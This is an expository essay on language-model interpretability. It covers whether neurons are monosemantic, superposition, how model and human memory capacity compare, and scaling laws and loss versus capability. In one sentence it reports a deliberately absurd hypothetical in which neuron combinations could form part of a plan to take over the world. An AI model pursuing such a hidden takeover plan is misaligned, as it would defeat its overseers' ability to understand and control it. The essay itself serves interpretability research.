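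The essay's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The 2020 paper presented this neuron as a mixture of unrelated concepts because it responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata looked at the images again and saw that they shared a V shape. This description also fits the neuron's responses to other images. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. It also responds to foxes but not to dobermanns or snail shells, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. These cases matter because people can usually invent a link between two things after the fact, but a real link should also predict what else activates the neuron.

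Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one pattern and then comes to detect related ones. *I Can See Everything*, a blog post that quotes the essay at length, describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy", then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The first and last patterns look unrelated to someone who hasn't seen the middle one. Superposition would put unrelated patterns in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, whereas recursive generalization puts patterns there because the network treats them as similar.

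The essay also reports that in OpenAI's 2023 project, Cammarata's team could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. Using modern AI tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain by about four percentage points either way.

For Qwen3-32B, a newer model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's output, since neurons in models like this one can produce both. The essay says results were similar in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

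Cammarata also claims that larger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise. One such neuron tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. The two audits are consistent with this claim but don't isolate the effect of size, because Qwen3-32B is also years newer than GPT-2 XL, had different training data and uses a different kind of neuron. The audits also measured different things, since one counted neurons while the other counted poles. Superposition theory would also predict some narrowing, because features don't have to share as much when a network has more room.

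### Objections and replies

Some people at OpenAI greeted the essay as a historic event. Other researchers were much less enthusiastic, including Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind. He found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

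The count depends heavily on how a concept is defined. *I Can See Everything* quotes Cammarata's proposal to treat a neuron's two or three meanings as a single group. That may be sensible for studying the neuron, but a model that can tell cats from cars has both concepts, even if they share a feature. The string of letters "diy" and the idea of doing something yourself could count as one concept or two. Under a strict definition, many of the neurons that Cammarata calls clean would have several meanings, even if those meanings are related.

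Nanda also worried that researchers who know part of what a neuron does cannot be sure they know all of it. In a deliberately absurd example reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. The example shows how a combination of neurons can mean something that is not in either neuron's description.

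*I Can See Everything* calls the essay a solid contribution that is overstated in places. It points out that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares two different models, GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B. The comparable rise is from 1.7% to 70%, and even that reflects better tools and a new judging method as well as a better understanding of the neurons.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. A revision on 30 October clarified that the InceptionV1 neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. The revision concedes part of the objection about definitions but keeps the claim that the mixture is not arbitrary. In November, Cammarata and colleagues at Goodfire followed up with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which studies a newer Qwen model. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports that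 its short descriptions of neurons predict when those neurons are strongly active. At least for strong activity, this answers the charge that the descriptions are made up after the fact, but a neuron's weak activity could still carry other concepts.

### What other studies of neurons found

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) compared feed-forward neurons with sparse autoencoder features as building blocks for explaining a model's behaviour, and found the neurons just as sparse. For subject–verb agreement, an explanation using neurons could be as small and as accurate as one using autoencoder features. This supports Cammarata's advice to study neurons directly.

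Shilov and colleagues, most of them also at Goodfire, looked for small groups of neurons that work together in Llama-3.1-8B. For each of ten million prompts, they picked the five neurons in each layer that most influenced the next word, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They tested each group on new prompts by switching it off to see whether the prediction changed. They then left the group on and switched off all the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers to see whether the group was enough by itself.

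One group of six neurons, in six layers, promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". For the prompt "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Without the six neurons, it becomes "crucial". When the researchers kept only these six of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, plus four that are nearly always important, the predictions hardly changed on most prompts that end in "an". Removing any one of the six also made almost no difference. Six clean neurons can therefore serve one function, so even a model made entirely of clean neurons could have fewer concepts than neurons.

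Such groups accounted for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with about 3% for a random baseline. Shilov and colleagues do not treat 10.3% as an upper limit, because their method covers only the last token of each prompt and can miss groups. The result is consistent with the audit of Qwen3-32B, because a neuron can have a clear main function even when a prediction depends on thousands of neurons.

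Most of the groups the team classified did simple work. About 42% completed common phrases and 20% suppressed particular words, while under 4% retrieved information or computed something. The researchers suggest that giving a function its own neurons uses up capacity, which may be worthwhile only for frequent functions that need exact answers. They did not test this, but it resembles a result from small artificial networks, where the most important features were the last to share dimensions.

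de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, examined the internal state that layers pass on, instead of the neurons in feed-forward blocks. They asked whether the individual numbers in that state mean anything, or whether only directions across many numbers do. In one test they matched each number in one model with its most similar counterpart in another and measured the correlation over 627 sentences. They then rotated the first model's state at random, which keeps all distances the same but mixes the individual numbers. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25.

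The drop was small, but it occurred for all 12 pairs of models, so the individual numbers carry some meaning. However, the rotation that gave the best match did much better than the original numbers. The order was the same when the researchers compared the models with linguistic features such as grammatical correctness. Most of what they were looking for therefore lay in directions that combine many numbers. They also note that a number can carry more meaning than a random direction and still respond to several things.

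### If most neurons have one main job

If Cammarata is right that nearly every neuron has one main job, Premise 1 as usually worded would lose much of its support, because a layer would have about as many main jobs as neurons, or fewer if some jobs are duplicates. The claim that a layer holds more features than dimensions would still be true, because a feed-forward block has several times as many neurons as the state has dimensions.

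GPT-2 XL's internal state has 1,600 dimensions, and each of its 48 feed-forward blocks has 6,400 neurons. Each neuron adds its own direction to the state when it is active. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular in that space, so if a block's 6,400 directions are distinct, some of them must overlap. By the Welch bound, the largest overlap must be at least 0.022. All 48 blocks write into the same 1,600 dimensions, which makes 192 neurons per dimension. Even if each neuron had only one function, later layers would still have to distinguish many overlapping directions.

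A neuron can also appear to represent a single concept when its input is in superposition. In Sanderson and Sun's example, the neuron for Michael Jordan is active only when both names are present. The directions for "Michael" and "Jordan" could each overlap slightly with thousands of others, but the neuron would remove most of that interference by subtracting one and setting negative results to zero. Someone who looked only at the neuron's output would not see the overlap.

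Counting poles can also miss superposition. If the number that Italy and Japan share in Olah's example were a neuron's output, each of its poles would represent exactly one concept, so an audit of poles would find no mixed concepts.

Even without superposition or rotated directions, a neuron can have several meanings because this lowers the model's loss. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise guesses among three words, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though no directions overlap.

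A network could distinguish more concepts than it has neurons even if each neuron detected only one feature. Ten neurons for colours and ten for shapes can tell apart 100 coloured shapes. Similarly, a neuron that detects V shapes could identify a cat in combination with a fur neuron, or a car in combination with a metal neuron. Whether the network stores those 100 combinations as concepts depends on how "concept" is defined.

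Superposition seems to give a large network almost unlimited room for concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions rises exponentially with width. If each concept needed its own neuron, the main change for the larger argument would be that a network's capacity for concepts grows only in proportion to its number of neurons. Premise 2's claim about growth would still hold, and Cammarata's report of narrower neurons in larger models supports it. But to argue that a network of practical size has room for every concept a superintelligence would use, one would have to estimate how many neurons those concepts need, instead of relying on the exponential growth in directions.

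Whether a model represents concepts as single neurons or as overlapping directions doesn't change what it can do. Qwen3-32B gives the same answers either way, and Amodei's idea that larger networks learn rarer patterns is compatible with both.

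## Whether a model's store of concepts exceeds a person's

Premise 2 includes the claim that a large model holds, or will hold, more concepts than any person. Nobody can check this by counting, because a list of a model's features depends on how researchers make it, and no one has such a list for a human brain. Researchers have estimated how many bits models and people can store, which allows a rougher comparison. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

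### Hinton's comparison

In a 2023 interview on CBS's 60 Minutes, Geoffrey Hinton said that the biggest chatbots had only about a trillion connections, while a human brain has about 100 trillion. Digital Scholarship quotes him as adding that a chatbot nevertheless "knows far more than you do", and that this suggests "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The trillion is an estimate, since OpenAI never published the size of GPT-4. Fortune reported Hinton's range as 500 billion to a trillion.

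Hinton claims that the chatbot knows more than a person and concludes that it may have a better way of learning. He later qualified the claim about knowledge, telling the comedian Jon Stewart in October 2025 that a friend who knows a lot about some subject is probably "a bit better than the large language model" on it, according to The Singju Post. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a model could still know more than a person in total without knowing more about every subject.

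### Why overlapping directions do not add information

A layer as wide as GPT-3's has room for about 20 trillion directions that overlap by at most 0.1. This number doesn't measure how many facts the model can store, because a direction works only as a label for a concept. To store a fact about the concept, the model needs parameters that link its direction to others, such as those of the neuron that links Michael Jordan to basketball.

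*MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) proves a limit on such links by counting. Suppose a model has W parameters and each takes up b bits. The parameters then have at most 2<sup>bW</sup> different settings, so the model can behave in at most 2<sup>bW</sup> different ways. Suppose it has to store K facts, each of which links one item, such as a person, to one of V values, such as cities. There are V<sup>K</sup> possible sets of facts, and each set needs a different setting of the parameters. Therefore

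bW ≥ K log₂ V.

Storing the home cities of a million people, with 1,024 possible cities, takes 10 bits per person, or 10 million bits in all. At 16 bits per parameter, the model needs at least 625,000 parameters to store them, however its directions are arranged.

GPT-3's 175 billion parameters could hold 350 billion bits of knowledge at 2 bits per parameter, a figure from the experiments below. That is less than 0.02 bits for each of 20 trillion directions. The model would run out of parameters to link its concepts long before it ran out of directions for them.

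### How many bits a parameter holds

The precision of a model's parameters limits how much it can store, but training might use only part of that capacity. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much it uses by inventing biographies of up to 10 million people. Each person had a random pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, which together amount to 47.6 bits. A model couldn't guess these details, so the researchers could work out from its errors how many bits it must have stored.

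The models had 1 million to 500 million parameters. When they met each fact 1,000 times in different wordings, the best ones stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. With 100 exposures per fact, storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter. Rounding the trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 made almost no difference, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced storage to 0.7 bits per parameter. After some further training, the models could also answer questions about the people, so they could use the knowledge they had stored.

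Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. The better a model predicts a string, the fewer bits it takes to encode the string using the model, and a model that has memorized the string saves nearly all 704. As the researchers added more strings, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

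Later results vary with the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits per parameter for a small set of extra parameters added to a trained model, though that set may have been able to hold more.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (October 2026), Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues report results that seem at first to conflict with these figures. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorise a given number of random facts perfectly, and found that the number of facts grew exponentially with width. A width of about 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, with only 4,617 parameters in the attention and feed-forward blocks combined.

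However, the model also had a table with a separate list of numbers for each of the 16,643 people, places and relations in the data. At that width, the table has about 316,000 parameters, 99% of the total. When Basareh and colleagues counted every parameter, the larger models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure, so the number of parameters still limits how much information a model can store.

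These experiments used small models and artificial data. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 published models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, on questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which explained 91% of the variance. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. This supports Premise 2's claim about growth, at least for facts, but doesn't show how many bits per parameter the largest models hold.

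At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could hold 2 trillion bits. That assumes that the ratio still holds in a model 2,000 times as large as any that Allen-Zhu and Li trained, and that each fact appears often enough in the training text. A model trained on ordinary web text would probably store less. When seven-eighths of the training text was useless, models trained on each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. When a special token marked the useful texts, they stored half as much. For a real model, 2 trillion bits is therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what it stores.

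### How much a person remembers

The best-known estimate for people is much smaller, at about a billion bits. Landauer (1986) reached it by several methods in *How Much Do People Remember?*, and Merkle (1988) explains the main one in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests used true/false or multiple-choice questions, so that even a vague memory would raise the score. He estimated how much people had retained by comparing their scores with those of people who hadn't seen the material. He then divided that amount by the time spent on the material, which gave nearly 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to about 3 billion bits in 70 years, before subtracting what a person forgets.

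Merkle considered Landauer's estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten, and noted that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also drew a detailed critique, to which Landauer replied. But other estimates don't suggest that it is far too low. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) estimates that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language itself, with a range of 0.8 million to 41 million. Nearly all of this is for the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each.

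Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people process information in their behaviour at about 10 bits per second. Even someone who stored everything at that rate for 100 years, without sleeping or forgetting, would have about 32 billion bits, or 4 gigabytes. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that other researchers contest the figure.

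Estimates based on the brain's connections, or synapses, are far higher. Larger synapses are usually stronger, so the number of distinguishable sizes indicates how much information a synapse could store. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, searched tissue from the rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, for places where one neuron connects twice to the same branch of another. Two such synapses have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength.

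In 17 pairs of this kind, the two synapses were nearly identical in size, with a typical variation of about 8%. The largest synapse in the sample was about 60 times the size of the smallest. Given the 8% variation, that range allows 26 distinguishable sizes, or 4.7 bits per synapse (log₂ 26). At that rate, 100 trillion synapses would hold 470 trillion bits.

Later studies gave lower estimates of how much each synapse can store. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024) found 24 synapse sizes and between 4.1 and 4.59 bits. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* reports only 5 sizes, or 2 bits, in another part of the hippocampus. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits for several mammals. For 100 trillion synapses, all these estimates, including the earlier one, give a range of 190 trillion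 to 470 trillion bits.

### Knowledge and physical capacity

The model has the larger store of usable knowledge, while the brain has the larger physical capacity:

| What one counts | Model with a trillion parameters | Person | Which is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable knowledge | up to 2 trillion bits | about 1 billion bits | the model, by up to 2,000 times |
| Physical capacity | 16 trillion bits, at 16 per parameter | 190 to 470 trillion bits | the person, by 12 to 29 times |

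Hinton's comparison takes the knowledge from the first line and the connections from the second. The first line is the relevant one for judging who knows more, though neither is wrong. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer with direct access to every synapse could read out all the information that synapses might hold, and a working brain can retrieve less. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant and that some synapses may not contribute to memory.

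The model would hold more usable knowledge than a person even if these estimates were far off. If a real model held only a tenth of its 2 trillion bits and Landauer's figure were ten times too low, the model would still hold 20 times as much as a person. Hinton's "hundreds of times more" is therefore plausible for facts that people can put into words. But the model can still lack facts that a person knows. Li found that even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name the field of a scientist with 10 to 50 citations, though all of that scientist's colleagues would know it.

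A model's capacity in bits also doesn't determine how many concepts it holds. If every concept took 300 bits, Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate for a word meaning, a billion bits would hold about 3 million concepts and 2 trillion bits nearly 7 billion. But a model could fill the same space with founding years and birthdays, which are facts that would add hardly any concepts.

Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has far more capacity than it needs to store them. By the figures in the table, the brain has at least 190,000 bits of capacity for every bit of usable knowledge, while a full model has 8. If Landauer was right, packing more knowledge into each connection could make that knowledge harder to use in new ways. Nobody has tested this by comparing people with models.

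### Brains also share neurons among concepts

Another objection is that if the brain also uses superposition, with the same neurons representing many concepts, then superposition can't by itself explain why a model would be superintelligent, since people aren't. The idea that brains work this way is older than language models. In *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, Hinton told WNYC Studios that he became interested in memory when a school friend described the theory that each memory involves neurons all over the brain.

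Some evidence suggests that the brain may use one neuron for each concept. In 2005 a team led by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga recorded single neurons in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to different pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston. Another responded to pictures of Halle Berry and to her written name. Neuroscientists call these neurons concept cells.

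A team that recorded a tiny sample of neurons and showed each patient about a hundred pictures found a neuron that responded to Jennifer Aniston. If the brain had only one such neuron, the team would almost certainly have missed it, so many neurons must respond to each person, and each of those neurons probably responds to many other things. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with her in Friends. That resembles Cammarata's account of neurons in language models, in which one neuron covers several related patterns.

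Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning, combine information more freely. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported on monkeys that had to remember two objects in order. Many of their prefrontal neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object in one version of the task but not another. Researchers call this mixed selectivity.

A neuron that detects a combination of objects can be useful. Suppose neuron A detects one object, neuron B detects another, and neuron C is active only when both are present. The sum A + B − 2C is then 1 if exactly one object is present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of A and B alone can separate these cases.

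Superposition represents more features than there are dimensions, whereas neuron C adds a third dimension to a code for two objects. The monkey recordings therefore show that brains share neurons among concepts, but not that brains use superposition in the strict sense. People also seem to have enough neurons not to need it. A brain has about 86 billion, or nearly 30,000 for each of the estimated 3 million concepts. Human intelligence apparently doesn't require more concepts than neurons, so there is weaker reason to think that a high ratio of concepts to neurons would be the source of superhuman ability.

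Someone who defends the larger argument can reply that models differ from people in quantity, speed and copying even if both share neurons among concepts. An engineer can pass on everything a trillion-parameter model has learned by copying a 2-terabyte file. Speech is much slower. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* gives its information rate as about 39 bits per second across 17 languages. At that rate, a person would have to talk nonstop for about 1,600 years to pass on 2 trillion bits. These advantages are real, but engineers could just as easily copy a model that had a separate neuron for every concept.

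### Learning from less data

Hinton's conclusion about learning depends on whether one measures it per connection or per hour of experience. A model holds up to 2 bits per connection, against about 0.00001 for a person, but a person learns far more per hour. According to *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), people have to learn everything they know in well under a million hours. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words, which would take a person 750 million hours to read at 250 words a minute. The experiments with invented biographies also suggest that models need more experience to learn, because they needed 1,000 exposures to each fact to reach 2 bits per parameter.

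One answer is that people take in much more than words. Zheng and Meister estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second. Over 20 years of waking life, this comes to about 7,500 times the 7 terabytes that the 15 trillion tokens take up on disk. The writer Gwern rejects this comparison and calls the raw rate meaningless. Someone who looks at a blank wall for an hour receives about a billion bits every second but learns almost nothing from them.

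Another answer is that evolution shapes the brain before any learning begins. Hinton gives this less weight for language. He told Persuasion that he doesn't believe in an inborn universal grammar, and that language models start with no knowledge of language and learn grammar very well just by seeing a lot of text. This shows that a network can learn grammar without built-in knowledge of it, but not that it can do so from as little language as a child hears.

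The model's method is therefore better at fitting knowledge into a limited number of connections, while the brain's is better at learning from limited experience. The model's need for many examples hardly matters for facts that appear in thousands of documents, since developers can supply the text. It matters more in a new field of research, where nobody has written those documents yet.

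## Whether room for more concepts explains why larger models do better

Larger language models predict text better than smaller ones. According to Premise 3, this is because they hold more concepts. Two theories link the improvement to features. In one, a larger network learns rare features that a smaller network leaves out, which fits Premise 3. In the other, the larger network holds the same features with less interference, so it improves without holding more concepts.

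### Scaling laws

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of −ln p. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Dario Amodei and colleagues reported that loss falls in a regular way as models, datasets and computation grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws and often write them as

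L = L₀ + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to measurements. L₀ is the loss that would remain for any model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of limited size and the third is the cost of limited data.

For Chinchilla, a set of models that DeepMind trained in 2022, a later analysis estimated α at about 0.35. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold therefore multiplies the size term by 10<sup>−0.35</sup>, or about 0.45. If the term were 0.30 for a model with a billion parameters, it would be 0.13 at 10 billion and 0.06 at 100 billion. The first tenfold increase would lower the loss by 0.17 and the second by 0.07. The formula describes this pattern but doesn't explain why it occurs.

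### The same features with less interference

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined whether overlaps between feature directions could explain why larger models do better. They used a version of the small network from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compresses a list of features and then reconstructs it. Most of their experiments had 1,000 features and widths from 10 to 100. The features' frequencies fell as a power of their rank. To control the amount of superposition, the researchers added a term to the training that either shrank the directions or pushed them towards a length of one.

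Shrinking the directions produced weak superposition. In the ideal case, a network of width m represents the m most frequent features perfectly and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i<sup>1.5</sup> and there are far more than m features. The total frequency of the ignored features then falls as 1/√m, so doubling the width lowers the loss by about 29%. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do, and a different set of frequencies would change the 29% figure.

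Under strong superposition, every feature has a direction and the loss comes from interference. When one feature is active, its overlap with another feature causes an error in reading the other. For two random directions of length one in m dimensions, where m is the model's width, we can choose the axes so that the first direction lies along the first axis. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the second direction. The squares of that direction's m coordinates add up to 1, and the direction is random, so each square has the same average, 1/m. The loss counts squared errors, so it falls as 1/m, and doubling the width halves it.

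The simulations matched this for a broad range of frequencies, though the loss fell faster when a few features were much more common than the others. But a network under strong superposition already represents every feature, so widening it adds no new concepts. It just makes the readings cleaner, as Bricken suggested to Patel. If this is the main reason larger models do better, the improvement depends on superposition rather than on a growing number of concepts. Weak superposition is closer to Amodei's idea that larger networks pick up rarer patterns.

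In the simulations by Guo and colleagues, too, the loss began to fall roughly as 1/m only once the network represented every feature, when the number it represented had stopped growing.

Superposition may also affect how fast a network learns. In the toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), a network without superposition learns features one after another, starting with the most important, while one with superposition learns all 1,024 in parallel and has a lower loss in the middle of training.

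### The test on real language models

To test their theory on language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature. A model's output layer has one direction for every token in its vocabulary and scores each token by how far the final internal state points along that direction. They examined models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap between token directions was roughly 1/m, as the theory predicts.

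They then measured the models' losses on four collections of text and fitted them with a term C/m<sup>a</sup>, with the same C and a for all the models, plus a constant for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04, where the theory predicts 1. For Chinchilla, they estimated that the number of parameters grows as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying this by 0.35, the exponent relating loss to the number of parameters, gives 0.88 ± 0.06. Both results are close to 1, but each falls short of it by at least twice its margin of error.

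The theory also predicts that this improvement ends once the width reaches the size of the vocabulary, because every token can then have its own perpendicular direction and the loss from overlaps disappears. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so it would have to be about four times as wide to reach that point. By the Chinchilla relation, that would take about 35 times as many parameters, or 6 trillion. Liu and colleagues add that language may contain more independent things than tokens, in which case the improvement would continue beyond that width.

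The test's main weakness is that it uses tokens in place of concepts. Some concepts, such as a broken promise, have no token of their own. Engineers also designed the output layer to give every token a direction, but a model may not have a direction for every concept. The output layer therefore can't show whether a small model leaves rare concepts out.

The 1/m overlaps are also weaker evidence than they may seem. The Welch bound requires 50,000 directions in a few thousand dimensions to have an average squared overlap of nearly 1/m or more. An average of about 1/m therefore shows that the directions are well spread out, but not that their overlaps cause the loss.

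Other mechanisms could produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same task, each with its own random error. Averaging m such answers divides the squared error by m, without superposition. They consider that theory less relevant to language models because it applies to networks with more capacity than they need. Wider models also usually have more layers, which makes the effect of width harder to isolate. Liu and colleagues expect the losses from limited width and limited depth to fall at similar rates in a well-designed model, but they didn't measure the two separately.

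### Rare tasks that small models forget

The scaling law implies that a small model cannot catch up with a sufficiently large one, even with unlimited text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, and for a fixed amount of it, the loss is lowest when the size and data terms are equal (assuming equal exponents). The loss of a large model trained this way exceeds L₀ by twice the model's size term, while the loss of a small model with unlimited data exceeds L₀ by only that model's size term. With exponents of 0.35, the large model has the lower loss if it is more than about seven times as large, because 7.2<sup>0.35</sup> is about 2.

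Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, started from a similar argument and asked what the small model fails to learn. They studied a simple network that learns 32 tasks at once. Each task depends on several features, each weighted by how much of the task it explains. They proved that the best network of width N keeps the N features with the highest utility, where a feature's utility is its weight times the frequency of its task.

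For example, suppose a common task makes up 50% of the training examples and a rare one makes up 1%, and the feature weights in each task are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.01. The common task's seventh feature has a utility of 0.5/49, or 0.0102, and its eighth has 0.5/64, or 0.0078. A network of width 7 therefore uses all its room for the common task, while a network of width 8 also keeps the rare task's first feature.

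This supports Premise 3 more directly than Liu and colleagues' theory does, because the wider network actually holds more features. But this network has no superposition. Its features are at right angles, and it holds exactly as many features as it has dimensions, so Premise 3 could be true even if Premise 1 were false.

Competition also affects what a network retains during training. Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for 1,280 training steps at a time and then showed many examples of it at once, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks briefly learned the task, but training on common tasks erased it before the next batch of examples. Wider networks kept part of what they had learned and built on it the next time. Once they had learned the common tasks well, further training on those tasks caused only small changes and didn't interfere with the rare task.

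The researchers looked for the same effect in OLMo, an open design for language models. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks. One task was to compare two symbols by their place in a hidden order, and the other was addition in which the numbers wrap around, as on a clock. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half of them for testing. Larger models learned rarer tasks than smaller models did. They also did well on examples they had never seen, which means they learned the rule and didn't just memorise answers.

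Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text disturbed the neurons that handled the comparison task. They compared the changes caused by ordinary text with the direction of change that would most improve performance on the task, using a scale on which 0 means no relation. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters, where it varied widely from batch to batch, and averaged almost exactly zero in the model with a billion parameters.

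Small models might therefore have room for a rare task and still fail to learn it. The simple network could learn each task at every size the researchers considered, but had difficulty learning all of them from one mixture. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing a model a task more often may be more efficient than making the model larger. They present their account as one of several complementary explanations and didn't test it on models with more than 4 billion parameters. Their account does fit Li's finding that larger models answer more questions about obscure facts.

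### Why lower loss is not the same as ability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that loss is nevertheless the best single measure of progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), he published the losses of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of written reasoning steps. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct next token rose only from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Small improvements in prediction accompanied large changes in ability, and Pachocki writes that nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

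One reason is that rare but important tokens barely affect the average loss. Suppose a certain skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 0.1. The average loss falls by only about 0.0005. A model could lower its average just as much by predicting commas slightly better.

Training for lower loss also rewards predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes, so a perfect predictor would continue a flawed proof with the same flaw. Yet prediction can be harder than writing. If an author multiplies two large primes and writes down the product before the primes, a model has to factor the product to predict what comes next, while the author only had to multiply. A model with low loss could therefore exceed human ability, but its low loss doesn't show that it does. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training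 perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the mismatch between loss and ability with the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable.

A larger gap opens after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results such as solving a science problem or writing working code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage, though it is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after the first. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

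| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. The large differences in score mostly came from later training and the written reasoning the models learned from it, rather than from any concepts they gained in pretraining.

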